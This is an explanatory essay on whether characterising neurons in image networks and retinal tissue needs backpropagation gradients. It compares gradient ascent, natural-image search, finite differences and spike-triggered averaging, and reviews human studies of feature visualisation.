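# Whether Characterising a Network's Neurons Requires Gradients from Backpropagation

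## What characterising a neuron means, and what a gradient adds

A neuron is a cell in nervous tissue or, in an artificial neural network, a computing element, also called a unit. Characterising a neuron means working out what it responds to and what its activity does. Physiologists do this by showing an animal chosen stimuli while they record from the cell, and computer scientists do something similar with the units of image classifiers and language models. Unlike physiologists, computer scientists know the strength (weight) of every connection in the network they study, so they can compute exactly how fast a unit's response would change if any part of the input changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing it. Whether characterising a neuron requires a gradient depends on what "characterise" means.

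### Three questions about one function

We can treat a neuron as a function f(x). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. The response f(x) is one number, which is an activation value in an artificial network and a spike count or fluorescence signal in tissue. Presenting one input and recording the response counts as one evaluation.

Characterising a neuron usually means finding out which inputs drive it. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) opens with this question. The answer is a preferred stimulus, an input that drives the neuron more strongly than others do. For a cell in the primary visual cortex, it might be an edge tilted at 45 degrees. The question covers every possible input, but nobody can present every possible image, so any answer depends on which inputs are tried.

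An experimenter may want to know how a neuron's response changes around a given image, that is, which small alterations to the image would raise the response and which would lower it. The answer is the gradient at that image, which may be quite different at another image.

Nothing about a neuron's inputs shows how it affects the rest of the system. A neuron could respond strongly to every face and still pass nothing on, if all its outgoing weights are zero. The direct way to find its effect is to intervene, by setting, silencing or stimulating the neuron, and measure what changes downstream.

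### A gradient worked by hand

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows what backpropagation does. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two intermediate units, h1 and h2, and the neuron under study, f:

- h1 = relu(2·x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
- f = 3·h1 − h2

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For the input (1, 0.5), the forward pass, which is the ordinary running of the network, gives h1 = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and h2 = 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so f = 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.

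The backward pass starts from f and works towards the inputs, using the chain rule at each stage. If a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the rate at which b changes with a times the rate at which c changes with b. If a affects c by several routes, the backward pass adds the products for all of them.

1. From f back to the intermediate units. Raising h1 by a small amount raises f by three times that amount, and raising h2 lowers f by the same amount. The rates are 3 and −1.
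2. Back through relu. Both units received positive sums, so relu passes small changes on unaltered, at a rate of 1. Had a unit received a negative sum, its rate would be 0 and that route would contribute nothing.
3. From the intermediate units back to the inputs. The input x1 reaches f through h1, at a rate of 3 × 2 = 6, and through h2, at a rate of −1 × 1 = −1, which makes 5. For x2 the two routes give 3 × (−1) = −3 and −1 × 1 = −1, which makes −4.

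The gradient at (1, 0.5) is therefore (5, −4), so increasing x1 and decreasing x2 slightly raises the response. Activation maximisation by gradient ascent repeats this step many times to synthesise an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible.

Backpropagation is best known for its use in training, where the input stays fixed and the gradient shows how to adjust the weights. Characterising a neuron uses the same method, but holds the weights fixed and varies the input. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input.

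The example also shows that a gradient describes the response only near one input. At (0, 0.5) both intermediate units receive negative sums, so the response is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0), which doesn't indicate how to change the inputs to increase the response. Yet if each input can range from 0 to 1, the strongest possible response is 6, at (1, 0). Evaluating the four corners of that range finds this maximum without any derivatives. This works because there are only two inputs and the maximum happens to be at a corner. With thousands of inputs, there are too many corners to try.

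The third question is about a neuron's downstream effect, such as the effect of h2 on the output f. Setting h2 to zero at (1, 0.5) raises f from 4 to 4.5. The derivative of f with respect to h2 is −1, which predicts the same change without the experiment. So a gradient can also help answer this question, provided it is the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, not of the neuron with respect to the input.

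### The same gradient by nudging, and its price

An investigator can get these numbers without knowing the weights. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the response from 4 to 4.05, and dividing that change by the increase in x1 gives 5. Raising x2 by 0.01 lowers the response from 4 to 3.96, which gives −4. This method, called finite differences, requires only the ability to choose inputs and read responses.

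The nudge has to be small. Lowering x1 by a full 1 switches off both intermediate units, so the response falls from 4 to 0 and the estimated rate is 4 instead of 5. In a computer, the nudge cannot be too small either, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers loses digits. Baydin and colleagues note that as the nudge shrinks, the approximation error falls while the rounding error grows until it dominates.

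The larger difficulty is the number of evaluations. Nudging takes one evaluation at the starting point and one more for each input, so two inputs need three evaluations. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so a single gradient requires 150,529 evaluations. Nudging each value both up and down is more accurate but takes about twice as many.

Backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the number of inputs. It saves computation by reusing intermediate rates. In the worked example, the backward pass computed the rates 3 and −1 once and used them for both inputs; in a large network it uses each such rate for every input that depends on it. One backward pass is enough because carrying derivatives backward takes one pass per output, and a neuron's response is a single output. Carrying them forward from the inputs would take one pass per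 input. According to Baydin and colleagues, the backward method takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. When they timed both methods on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, numerical differentiation took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula, and the backward method took 1.96 times as long. With one variable, numerical differentiation was faster, at 1.08 times against 1.52. Backpropagation also needs extra memory, since it has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass.

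This explains where finite differences are still used. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives two main uses: differentiating black-box functions with few inputs, and checking that a program computes its gradients correctly.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, put a typical recording experiment at 100 to 10,000 images. Estimating one finite-difference gradient for one colour image would take about fifteen times the upper figure, and more in practice, because real neurons don't respond identically to the same image every time.

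Suppose readings of f in the worked example have a standard deviation of 0.1. Nudging x1 by 0.01 changes the true response by only 0.05, so a single pair of readings would give almost no information about the rate. To get a standard error of a tenth of the true rate, the experimenter would have to average about 800 readings at each of the two points. A nudge of 0.1 would reduce that to about 8, but larger nudges are more likely to cross a bend in the function. Anyone who estimates gradients from a living cell has to make this trade-off between the number of readings and the risk of crossing a bend.

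### What an investigator can get at

Four kinds of access matter, and they do not always come together.

| Access | What it permits | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs only | Varying the input and observing what the whole system produces; no single neuron is visible | A commercial language model behind a chat window |
| A neuron's response | Recording f(x) for any input the investigator can present | An electrode or a fluorescence microscope in tissue; activation values in an artificial network |
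| Intervention on a neuron | Silencing or driving it and measuring the consequences | Optogenetics, which controls genetically modified cells with light; overwriting an activation value in software |
| Connections and weights | Backpropagation, and with it exact gradients | Networks that run on the investigator's own computer |

Someone who has an artificial network's weights and the software to run it can do everything in the table. But a person can read a neuron's response to ten thousand inputs without having any exact derivatives.

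The literature on auditing AI systems makes a similar distinction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the outputs for given inputs. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the interior, which can include activations, and white-box access includes weights, activations and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses the same three levels, and also places hidden activations under grey-box access and gradients under white-box access. A company could therefore let outsiders read its model's neurons and still withhold gradients. The 2026 paper reports that companies often provide neither, so outside evaluators work from outputs alone.

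An investigator can also obtain gradients without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which an auditor may run any computation on a model but cannot copy its weights. Backpropagation works there because the machine that runs it has the weights. "Gradient access" therefore means the ability to run backpropagation through the network under study, under any arrangement.

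The two fields define "black-box" differently. For the auditors, it rules out any view of inner neurons. Xiao and Kreiman call the brain a black box even though an electrode can record from one of its neurons directly, because they lack the connections and weights. In this wider sense, which suits the comparison between tissue and artificial networks, a black-box method uses only inputs and the neuron's measured responses.

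### Why tissue gives responses without gradients

An electrode beside a cell in the visual cortex measures f(x) but not the rates at the intermediate steps. To run the backward pass of the worked example, the experimenter would need to know which cells connect the eye to the recorded cell, how strongly and with what sign each one acts on the next, and how each converts its total input into a response. No technique measures all of this for the brain as a whole.

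Wiring diagrams have closed part of the gap. A connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in part of a nervous system, and researchers now have complete ones for the fruit fly's central nervous system. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of the field, lists what such a map leaves out. The number of synapses between two cells only roughly indicates how strong their connection is. Researchers have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from its neurotransmitter, which they can predict from the images, though with errors. Maps of chemical synapses omit direct electrical coupling between cells, and a static map cannot show how the animal's state alters the circuit.

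These omissions can change gradients even when the wiring stays the same, as the small network shows. Suppose a map of it gave every connection and the size of every weight, but not the sign of the link from x2 to h1. If that link is excitatory, the response at (1, 0.5) is 7 and the gradient is (5, 2), so x2 raises the response instead of lowering it. If the signs are right but h2 needs a sum above 2 to respond, rather than above 1, h2 stays silent and the gradient is (6, −3).

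The most thorough attempt to build a working model from wiring supports this. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, based on the measured wiring of the fly's motion pathways. Even with the wiring and some simplifying assumptions, 734 quantities were still unknown, such as the time constant of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse. The researchers set these by backpropagation, training the model to detect motion in video without using any recordings of neural activity. The model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

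But the gradients in that work run through the model, not the fly, and the wiring did not fully determine the model's parameters: the group trained 50 versions on the same connectome and got a variety of settings. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two clusters of these models had almost the same average error on the task (5.297 and 5.316) but opposite preferred directions for T4c, a type of motion-sensitive cell. At least one cluster must be wrong about the living cell, even though its gradients are exact, and only a recording can show which one.

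Intervention is easier to come by in tissue than gradients are. In the fly, researchers can use genetic tools to target a chosen cell type and then silence or activate it with light, and Kyllmann and Keesey describe several cases in which such experiments tested a prediction drawn from the connectome. An experimenter can thus learn what a cell does to the animal's behaviour without knowing the weights of its synapses. (Whether brains themselves learn by something like backpropagation is a different question from whether an experimenter can run it on them.)

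### Four situations that the word "gradient" can hide

A claim that a method "uses gradients" or "works without gradients" is hard to judge without knowing which of four possible kinds of gradients is meant.

- Gradients through the studied network. The investigator runs backpropagation on the very network that contains the neuron. The derivatives are exact and cheap, and so far this is possible only in artificial networks.
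- Gradients estimated from the neuron's responses. Nudging is the plainest example, and averaging over many random stimuli is another. No knowledge of the weights is necessary, but the estimate costs many evaluations and inherits the noise of the recording.
- Gradients through a fitted model. The investigator records responses, trains an artificial network to predict them, and runs backpropagation through this surrogate model. The derivatives are exact for the surrogate. How well they hold for the cell depends on the quality of the fit, including its quality for inputs unlike any in the recordings.
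- No gradients at all. The investigator ranks the responses to a fixed set of stimuli, or breeds new stimuli from the most effective ones with a genetic algorithm, or intervenes on the neuron and measures the result.

A physiologist can use any of the last three, and the differences between them matter in practice. Xiao and Kreiman give two criteria for choosing between searching directly on the neuron and using a fitted model: how many evaluations each approach uses, and whether a stimulus that works on the model also works on the neuron. A direct search meets the second criterion automatically, since every score comes from the neuron itself. With a fitted model, the experimenter must return to the same neuron, show it the stimulus that the model's gradients produced, and count the spikes.

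## Units in image networks: gradient ascent compared with natural images

Image classifiers are a good test of whether gradients help, because researchers who have the weights can study the same units with and without gradients. Most of the research concerns convolutional networks. A unit in such a network applies one small filter at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations, and researchers usually average the map to get the unit's response.

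### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation starts from an image x, typically random noise, and repeats one update:

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

The user chooses the step size η and when to stop. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule as Dumitru Erhan and colleagues set it out in a 2009 technical report. In general the method can find only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

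In the two-input network from the worked example, gradient ascent can reach the maximum or get stuck, depending on where it starts. With a step size of 0.05 and inputs limited to the range 0 to 1, it moves from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.3), (1, 0.1) and then (1, 0). The response rises from 4 to 4.8, 5.6 and then 6, the highest possible value. Starting from (0, 0.5), it doesn't move, because the gradient there is zero.

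When the input is a whole image, plain gradient ascent tends to produce something that looks like noise. Suppose a unit adds up the 150,528 values of a colour image, with weights of +0.01 and −0.01 scattered in no visible pattern. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the response by about 15, although hardly anyone would notice the change. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 raises the response by at most 0.01. Real units are more complex, but they can also respond strongly to many tiny, coordinated changes, and gradient ascent finds these because it adjusts each pixel separately.

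Researchers therefore restrict the search in several ways:

- Penalties. The search maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for unwanted images and λ sets how much that matters. Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. A penalty on the squared pixel values discourages extreme ones.
- Random shifts and rotations. The program moves the image slightly before each step. A speckle pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect, while an edge or an eye still activates the unit after a small shift.
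- A change of coordinates. The search adjusts waves of different spatial frequencies instead of pixels, scaled so that fine detail doesn't dominate. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a stricter version, MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only its phase, which determines where its peaks fall.
- An image generator. A trained network G turns a latent code z into an image, and the search adjusts z to maximise f(G(z)), running backpropagation through both networks. The results look like pictures because G produces little else. (Xiao and Kreiman's XDream searches a generator's codes without gradients.)

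All these restrictions affect what the final image shows. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object in *VITAL* that when a generator is used, it is unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the broader concern that hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases.

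### From a technical report to DeepDream

Erhan's report appeared before deep networks dominated image recognition. A few years later, Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to convolutional classifiers. Google made it famous in 2015 with DeepDream, a program by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka. DeepDream can start from a photograph instead of noise and strengthen whatever a chosen unit or layer responds to in it. After enough repetitions, animals appear in pictures that had none. The public knew DeepDream mainly as a way to make art.

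Two years later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Schubert (2017) turned the technique into a systematic way of studying a network. They found that simple methods could produce images as good as any at the time, and that standard optimisation techniques could solve many of the remaining problems. The article covered every channel of GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Google Research's blog post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. "Feature visualisation" became the usual name for activation maximisation in image networks, and the human tests of 2020 and 2021 used Olah and Schubert's version.

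### Describing the same units without gradients

The simplest alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record each unit's responses and find the images that activate it most. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* lists lower computation as an advantage of synthesis over this search. That may be true for one unit, but a single pass through the collection ranks the images for every unit, whereas synthesis has to be run separately for each. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per image. At that rate, producing one image for each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take about two days.

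Much of a photograph has nothing to do with a unit's response. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features in early layers that respond to just one small patch, so a viewer learns little from the whole image. It shows the patches instead. Cropping doesn't help when two things always occur together. For example, a unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs could be responding to the eyes or to the whole face.

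In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a score. They compared the areas where each unit was active with areas that people had marked in a collection of images as objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials or colours. A common measure of overlap divides the number of pixels in both areas by the number in either. If a unit is active over 800 pixels, a marked dog covers 1,000 and they share 600, the overlap is 600/1,200, or 0.5. If a unit's overlap with a concept exceeds a threshold, the unit is labelled with that concept.

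Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether single units are worth studying. If random combinations of units matched concepts just as well, single units would not be special. The longer version of their work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single units matched concepts significantly better than random combinations did.

The method can find only concepts that someone has labelled. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) adds that matching a labelled concept and being understandable to a person do not always go together.

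MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language model agent that runs experiments on a unit. It can also process images and write code to call other programs. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses MAIA to label visual concepts, gives a compact version of MAIA's instructions. The agent first receives the natural images that activate the unit most. It can then generate new images from text, edit existing ones and read the unit's response to each. The instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per round, and the agent must give a description after 25 rounds. Three images per round would make 75 evaluations, fewer than in the smallest recording experiment Xiao and Kreiman describe.

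By editing images, MAIA can test separately the effects of features that usually appear together in photographs. For example, it can remove a dog's eyes from a picture, leave the rest of the face, and check whether the unit's response falls. This requires no gradient through the unit, but it depends on how well the image editor follows instructions.

In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced evaluation of automatic descriptions, the MAIA agent produced no description on its first run for about 10 units of one network and 20 of another. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o because other models they considered often failed to write working code. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor to MAIA, SAIA, which can reuse the results of earlier experiments and has extra tools for summarising what a set of images has in common.

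### What people learn from the images

These methods are all meant to help people understand a unit, and several groups have measured whether they do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two photographs, one that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strongly activating one. As a guide, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all natural. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

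The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. With natural images they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. They scored close to chance without any reference images, so the synthetic images helped a good deal, but the researchers had included natural images only as a baseline for the synthetic ones to beat. The results were nearly the same for units that Olah's team had picked as especially interpretable and units picked at random.

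A second experiment, with 23 people, compared experts with lay participants. The experts did no better, and both groups were more accurate with natural images than with synthetic ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73% if it was natural and about 65% if it was synthetic.

The test arguably favours natural images, since the participants had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it limits the result to one kind of knowledge, the ability to predict which photographs will activate a unit.

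In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the main argument for synthesis, that it isolates what causes a unit's response. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering a different 90 × 90 pixel square in each copy. Covering one square reduced the response as much as possible, and covering the other reduced it as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes rather than its whole face should do well.

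The study recruited 323 online participants and also tested two of the researchers. Online participants averaged 60% without reference images and about 67% with synthetic ones. They averaged 66 or 67% with natural images, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, reached 63% without any information about the unit. Neither synthetic nor natural images helped much, and synthetic images had no advantage even though this test should have favoured them.

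*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended Borowski's test to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants scored about 80% with natural images, and did better with them than with synthetic images in every comparison. The gap was smaller for a network trained to resist adversarial patterns, which are small, often invisible changes that mislead a classifier. This fits the account of why plain gradient ascent produces noise.

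The same study included a slightly harder version of the task for two of the networks. Participants chose between images from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses and correspondingly weak ones, rather than between the most extreme photographs. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with natural ones. Even people who do well on the easier version may therefore know little about how a unit behaves across its range.

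Colin and colleagues have since found a flaw in this kind of test. They repeated it for two networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other. The weakly activating references still showed what the unit did not respond to, which sometimes let participants eliminate the wrong answer.

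Elimination could also explain part of the gap between natural and synthetic images, if natural examples make it easier to see what a unit doesn't respond to. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because natural images still did better when Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating references. Natural images led by 8 or 9 points with a single image. They led by 19 points (91% against 72%) with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, though the wider lead may also come from the larger number of images.

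### When a synthesised image misleads

Even a clear synthetic image might show something other than what the unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first proved this was possible by building networks in which it happens. In one example, they started with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and a new unit that passes on the feather unit's response for photographs and the doughnut unit's response for everything else. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so it follows the doughnut unit's gradient and produces a picture of a doughnut, even though the new unit responds to feathers in photographs.

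Geirhos and colleagues repeated this circuit to rearrange the synthetic images for the whole last layer of Inception V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that stay inactive for photographs but become active at the unusually high responses that synthesis produces. It made all 512 units in one layer of another network yield almost the same synthetic image without changing accuracy. They conclude that an outside auditor can't rely on feature visualisation to check a model that someone else trained.

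Most networks contain no such traps, so they also tested an unmodified Inception V1. They took the synthetic image for a class, such as cats, and compared its activations in each layer with those from photographs of cats. If the image shows what the network responds to in cat photographs, it should activate many of the same units. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The main test covered one network, one synthesis method and only the units in the final layer. An advantage of using those units is that the class each one stands for is already known.

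Suppose two units share the same strongest input, with a response of 10, and the same weakest input, with a response of 0, but one responds at about 9 to nearly everything else and the other at about 1. A person who has seen only the two extremes can't tell these units apart, and the safest prediction for a new image is 5, which may be wrong by almost 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong further assumptions, no method that uses only these extremes can guarantee a better prediction for a neural network, or a correct answer about whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

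This is a worst-case result, and people's above-chance scores suggest that real units are often more predictable. It also has little to do with gradients, since a set of top photographs also shows only one end of a unit's range, and Geirhos and colleagues note that someone can manipulate those too. But a researcher with a collection of photographs can also look at images from the middle of the range, or test a prediction on new ones. The layer-by-layer comparison is more specific evidence against synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthetic images useful for exploration, and recommend always combining them with natural images and other methods.

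### What synthesis can add, and the newer tests

Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than natural ones do, so the best photograph in a collection may be well below a unit's maximum. Photographs alone therefore can't show how strongly a unit can respond, or whether unnatural inputs can drive it. The other claimed advantage of synthesis, separating features that occur together in nature, has less support. It did not appear in the occlusion test, and an agent such as MAIA can try to separate such features by editing images.

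Some researchers blame the poor results on the older synthesis methods. Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL, which uses a different target from activation maximisation. For a given internal unit, VITAL first finds the natural image patches that activate it most. It then uses backpropagation to adjust a synthetic image until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those the patches cause. This discourages repeated patterns, which would produce far more high activations than a real image does. A further step gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit. This helps keep irrelevant features out of the image, such as the grass behind an animal when the unit responds to ears.

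VITAL is a large improvement over earlier synthesis methods. CLIP, a separate model, correctly classified 66.6% of the images VITAL made for ResNet-50's classes, compared with 12.9% of MACO's images and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images received better ratings than those of other synthesis methods, and participants' own descriptions of its class images were closer to the correct class.

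But that study compared VITAL with other synthetic images, not with natural ones. For inner units, participants rated how well each image matched patches that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL uses such patches to make its images. A high rating shows that the synthetic image resembles the patches, but not that a person learns more from it than from looking at the patches themselves. VITAL also depends on a search through natural images, so its gradients can add to that search but can't replace it.

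Other recent methods again use image generators. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two that search for a text prompt from which a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, will produce a picture that strongly activates a unit. It argues that these methods work poorly for units inside a network and proposes an alternative.

In the largest recent human study, by Colin and colleagues, 377 participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words, instead of answering two-choice questions. The features are combinations of units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Because participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine natural images and maps of where the feature was active together, the study can compare networks but not the two kinds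 of image. It also found that confidence is a poor guide to how well people can locate features. Of the six networks, the one whose features participants described most confidently came last in the clicking task.

The only direct comparisons are still the studies from 2020, 2021 and 2023. In them, natural images were better than gradient-ascent images for predicting which photographs activate a unit, but neither kind was better for predicting how covering part of a photograph affects the unit's response. VITAL's images may well do better than the gradient-ascent images in those studies. Testing this would require showing one group only VITAL's images and another only the natural patches used to make them, then asking both to predict the unit's response to new photographs.

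## Retinal cells: estimating the gradient from spikes

Experimenters can't run backpropagation on living tissue, but they can estimate a cell's gradient from its responses. This is easiest in the retina, which they can remove from the eye, keep alive for hours, and lay on an array of electrodes while projecting images onto it. The electrodes pick up spikes from the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. ON ganglion cells fire when the light in their part of the image increases, OFF cells fire when it decreases, and ON-OFF cells fire in both cases.

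Early work on these cells used no gradients. For the 1959 paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, the experimenters showed frogs spots, edges and moving objects while they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They looked for a stimulus that made a fibre respond strongly, then varied it to see which of its properties mattered. According to *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), one group of fibres responded to small dark objects and hardly at all to straight edges. Unlike testing with white noise, this approach depends on somebody thinking of the right stimulus.

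### Averaging the noise before each spike

The usual white-noise stimulus is a flickering checkerboard in which each square changes brightness at random from frame to frame. A ganglion cell's response depends on the last fraction of a second of the stimulus, so its input x has to include several frames. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives an example with 256 squares, three colours and 15 frames, which makes 11,520 numbers. Each number is a deviation from average brightness, so it can be negative.

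The spike-triggered average is the sum of the stimuli that preceded each spike, divided by the number of spikes. Suppose a display has two squares. The stimulus (1, −1) evokes two spikes, (1, 1) evokes one, and (−1, 1) evokes none. The average is [2·(1, −1) + (1, 1)]/3, or (1, −0.33), so this cell seems to prefer a bright first square and a slightly dark second one. A real experiment needs thousands of spikes for chance patterns in the noise to average out.

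For an ON cell in a macaque retina, Chichilnisky found that the average stimulus 45 milliseconds before a spike was a bright patch with a faint dark surround. The average faded to nothing about 200 milliseconds before the spike, which shows how far back the stimulus still affected the cell. The strengths of the red, green and blue components indicated how much each type of colour receptor contributed. An OFF cell recorded at the same time gave the opposite pattern. The experimenter can use one stimulus for every cell on the array, because a separate average can be computed for each.

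White noise also uses a limited recording efficiently, because it varies all the squares in every presentation. With finite differences, each of 1,000 squares gets only a thousandth of the presentations. When most of the uncertainty comes from the cell's own variability, white noise can reduce the number of presentations needed by a factor close to the number of squares.

Chichilnisky justified the average with the linear-nonlinear model. In this model, the cell multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a firing rate, so that f(x) = N(w·x). The function N can include a threshold or a maximum rate. Gaussian white noise has no preferred direction, so every stimulus has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of w. The two have the same weighted sum, so they evoke the same average response, and adding them cancels everything that doesn't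 lie along w. The spike-triggered average is therefore proportional to w.

Once w is known up to a scale factor, the experimenter can find N by grouping moments with similar weighted sums and averaging the spike counts in each group. For one macaque cell, the completed model predicted the spikes in a new trial with an error of 0.384 per time bin, compared with 0.382 when the prediction was the average of nine earlier trials with the same stimulus. The model described a second cell less well, with an error of 0.499 compared with 0.465 from many repeated trials. Across 25 macaque cells and 12 salamander cells, the model was generally nearly as accurate as repeated trials, at least for white noise.

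### Why the average points along the gradient

Chichilnisky's proof assumes that a single set of weights determines the response. Stein's identity links the average to the gradient without that assumption.

Take one input x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope of its density p(x) is −(x/σ²)·p(x), which means that x·p(x) = −σ²·p′(x). Substituting this into the average of x times the response gives

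E[x·f(x)] = ∫ x·f(x)·p(x) dx = −σ² ∫ f(x)·p′(x) dx.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and reverses the sign. The boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero far faster than any realistic response grows. The result is

E[x·f(x)] = σ² ∫ f′(x)·p(x) dx = σ²·E[f′(x)].

With several independent inputs, the same steps work for each one, so E[x·f(x)] = σ²·E[gradient of f]. The spike-triggered average is the left-hand side divided by the mean response, so it points along the gradient averaged over all the noise stimuli. *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding* (2008) applies integration by parts to the spike-triggered average in this way, and *Features and dimensions*, a study of motion-sensitive cells in the fly, gives a version for correlated inputs.

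The identity tolerates kinks. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, state it in a form that covers networks built from relu, and note that the left-hand side requires only forward passes. If the response jumps, as it would at a perfectly sharp threshold, the average gives the gradient of a blurred version of f instead. (Natural evolution strategies, a family of search methods, rest on a related identity.)

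Three small cases with two inputs and σ = 1 show what the average can and can't reveal.

First, let f = max(0, x1), a cell that responds in proportion to x1 when x1 is positive and does not respond to x2. The product x1·f equals x1² when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1/2. The average of x2·f is 0 because the response does not depend on x2. The gradient is (1, 0) for half of the stimuli and (0, 0) for the other half, so its mean is also (1/2, 0). The spike-triggered average is this vector divided by the mean response, about 0.40, which gives about (1.25, 0).

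Now let f = x1². This cell responds whenever x1 differs from zero. Each stimulus with a positive x1 has an equally likely counterpart with the opposite x1 that evokes the same response, so the two cancel in the average. The gradient, (2·x1, 0), also averages to zero. The identity holds, but an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the cell had no preference, although it is highly selective for x1.

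Finally, if f is still x1² but the noise is centred on (1, 0), we can average the noise alone, leaving out the fixed centre. If d is the noise in x1, the average in that direction is E[d·(1 + d)²] = E[d + 2d² + d³] = 2, so the result is (2, 0). Centring the noise on (−1, 0) gives (−2, 0). These are the exact gradients at those centres. If x1 is brightness relative to grey, the same cell looks like an ON cell on a bright background and an OFF cell on a dark one.

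### Recovering what the average misses

Spike-triggered covariance handles the second case by comparing the variance of the stimuli that evoke spikes with the variance of all stimuli. For f = x1², stimuli with x1 far from zero evoke more spikes. The response-weighted mean of x1² is E[x1⁴]/E[x1²] = 3, compared with 1 for all stimuli. The mean of x2² is 1 in both cases. The increase of 2 in the variance of x1 shows that the cell's response depends on x1.

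*Features and dimensions* shows that the change measures the mean second derivatives of the response. Applying Stein's identity twice gives, for independent noise,

change in spread = σ⁴ · E[second derivatives of f] / E[f].

Here the second derivative with respect to x1 is 2 and the mean response is 1, so the formula gives the same change of 2.

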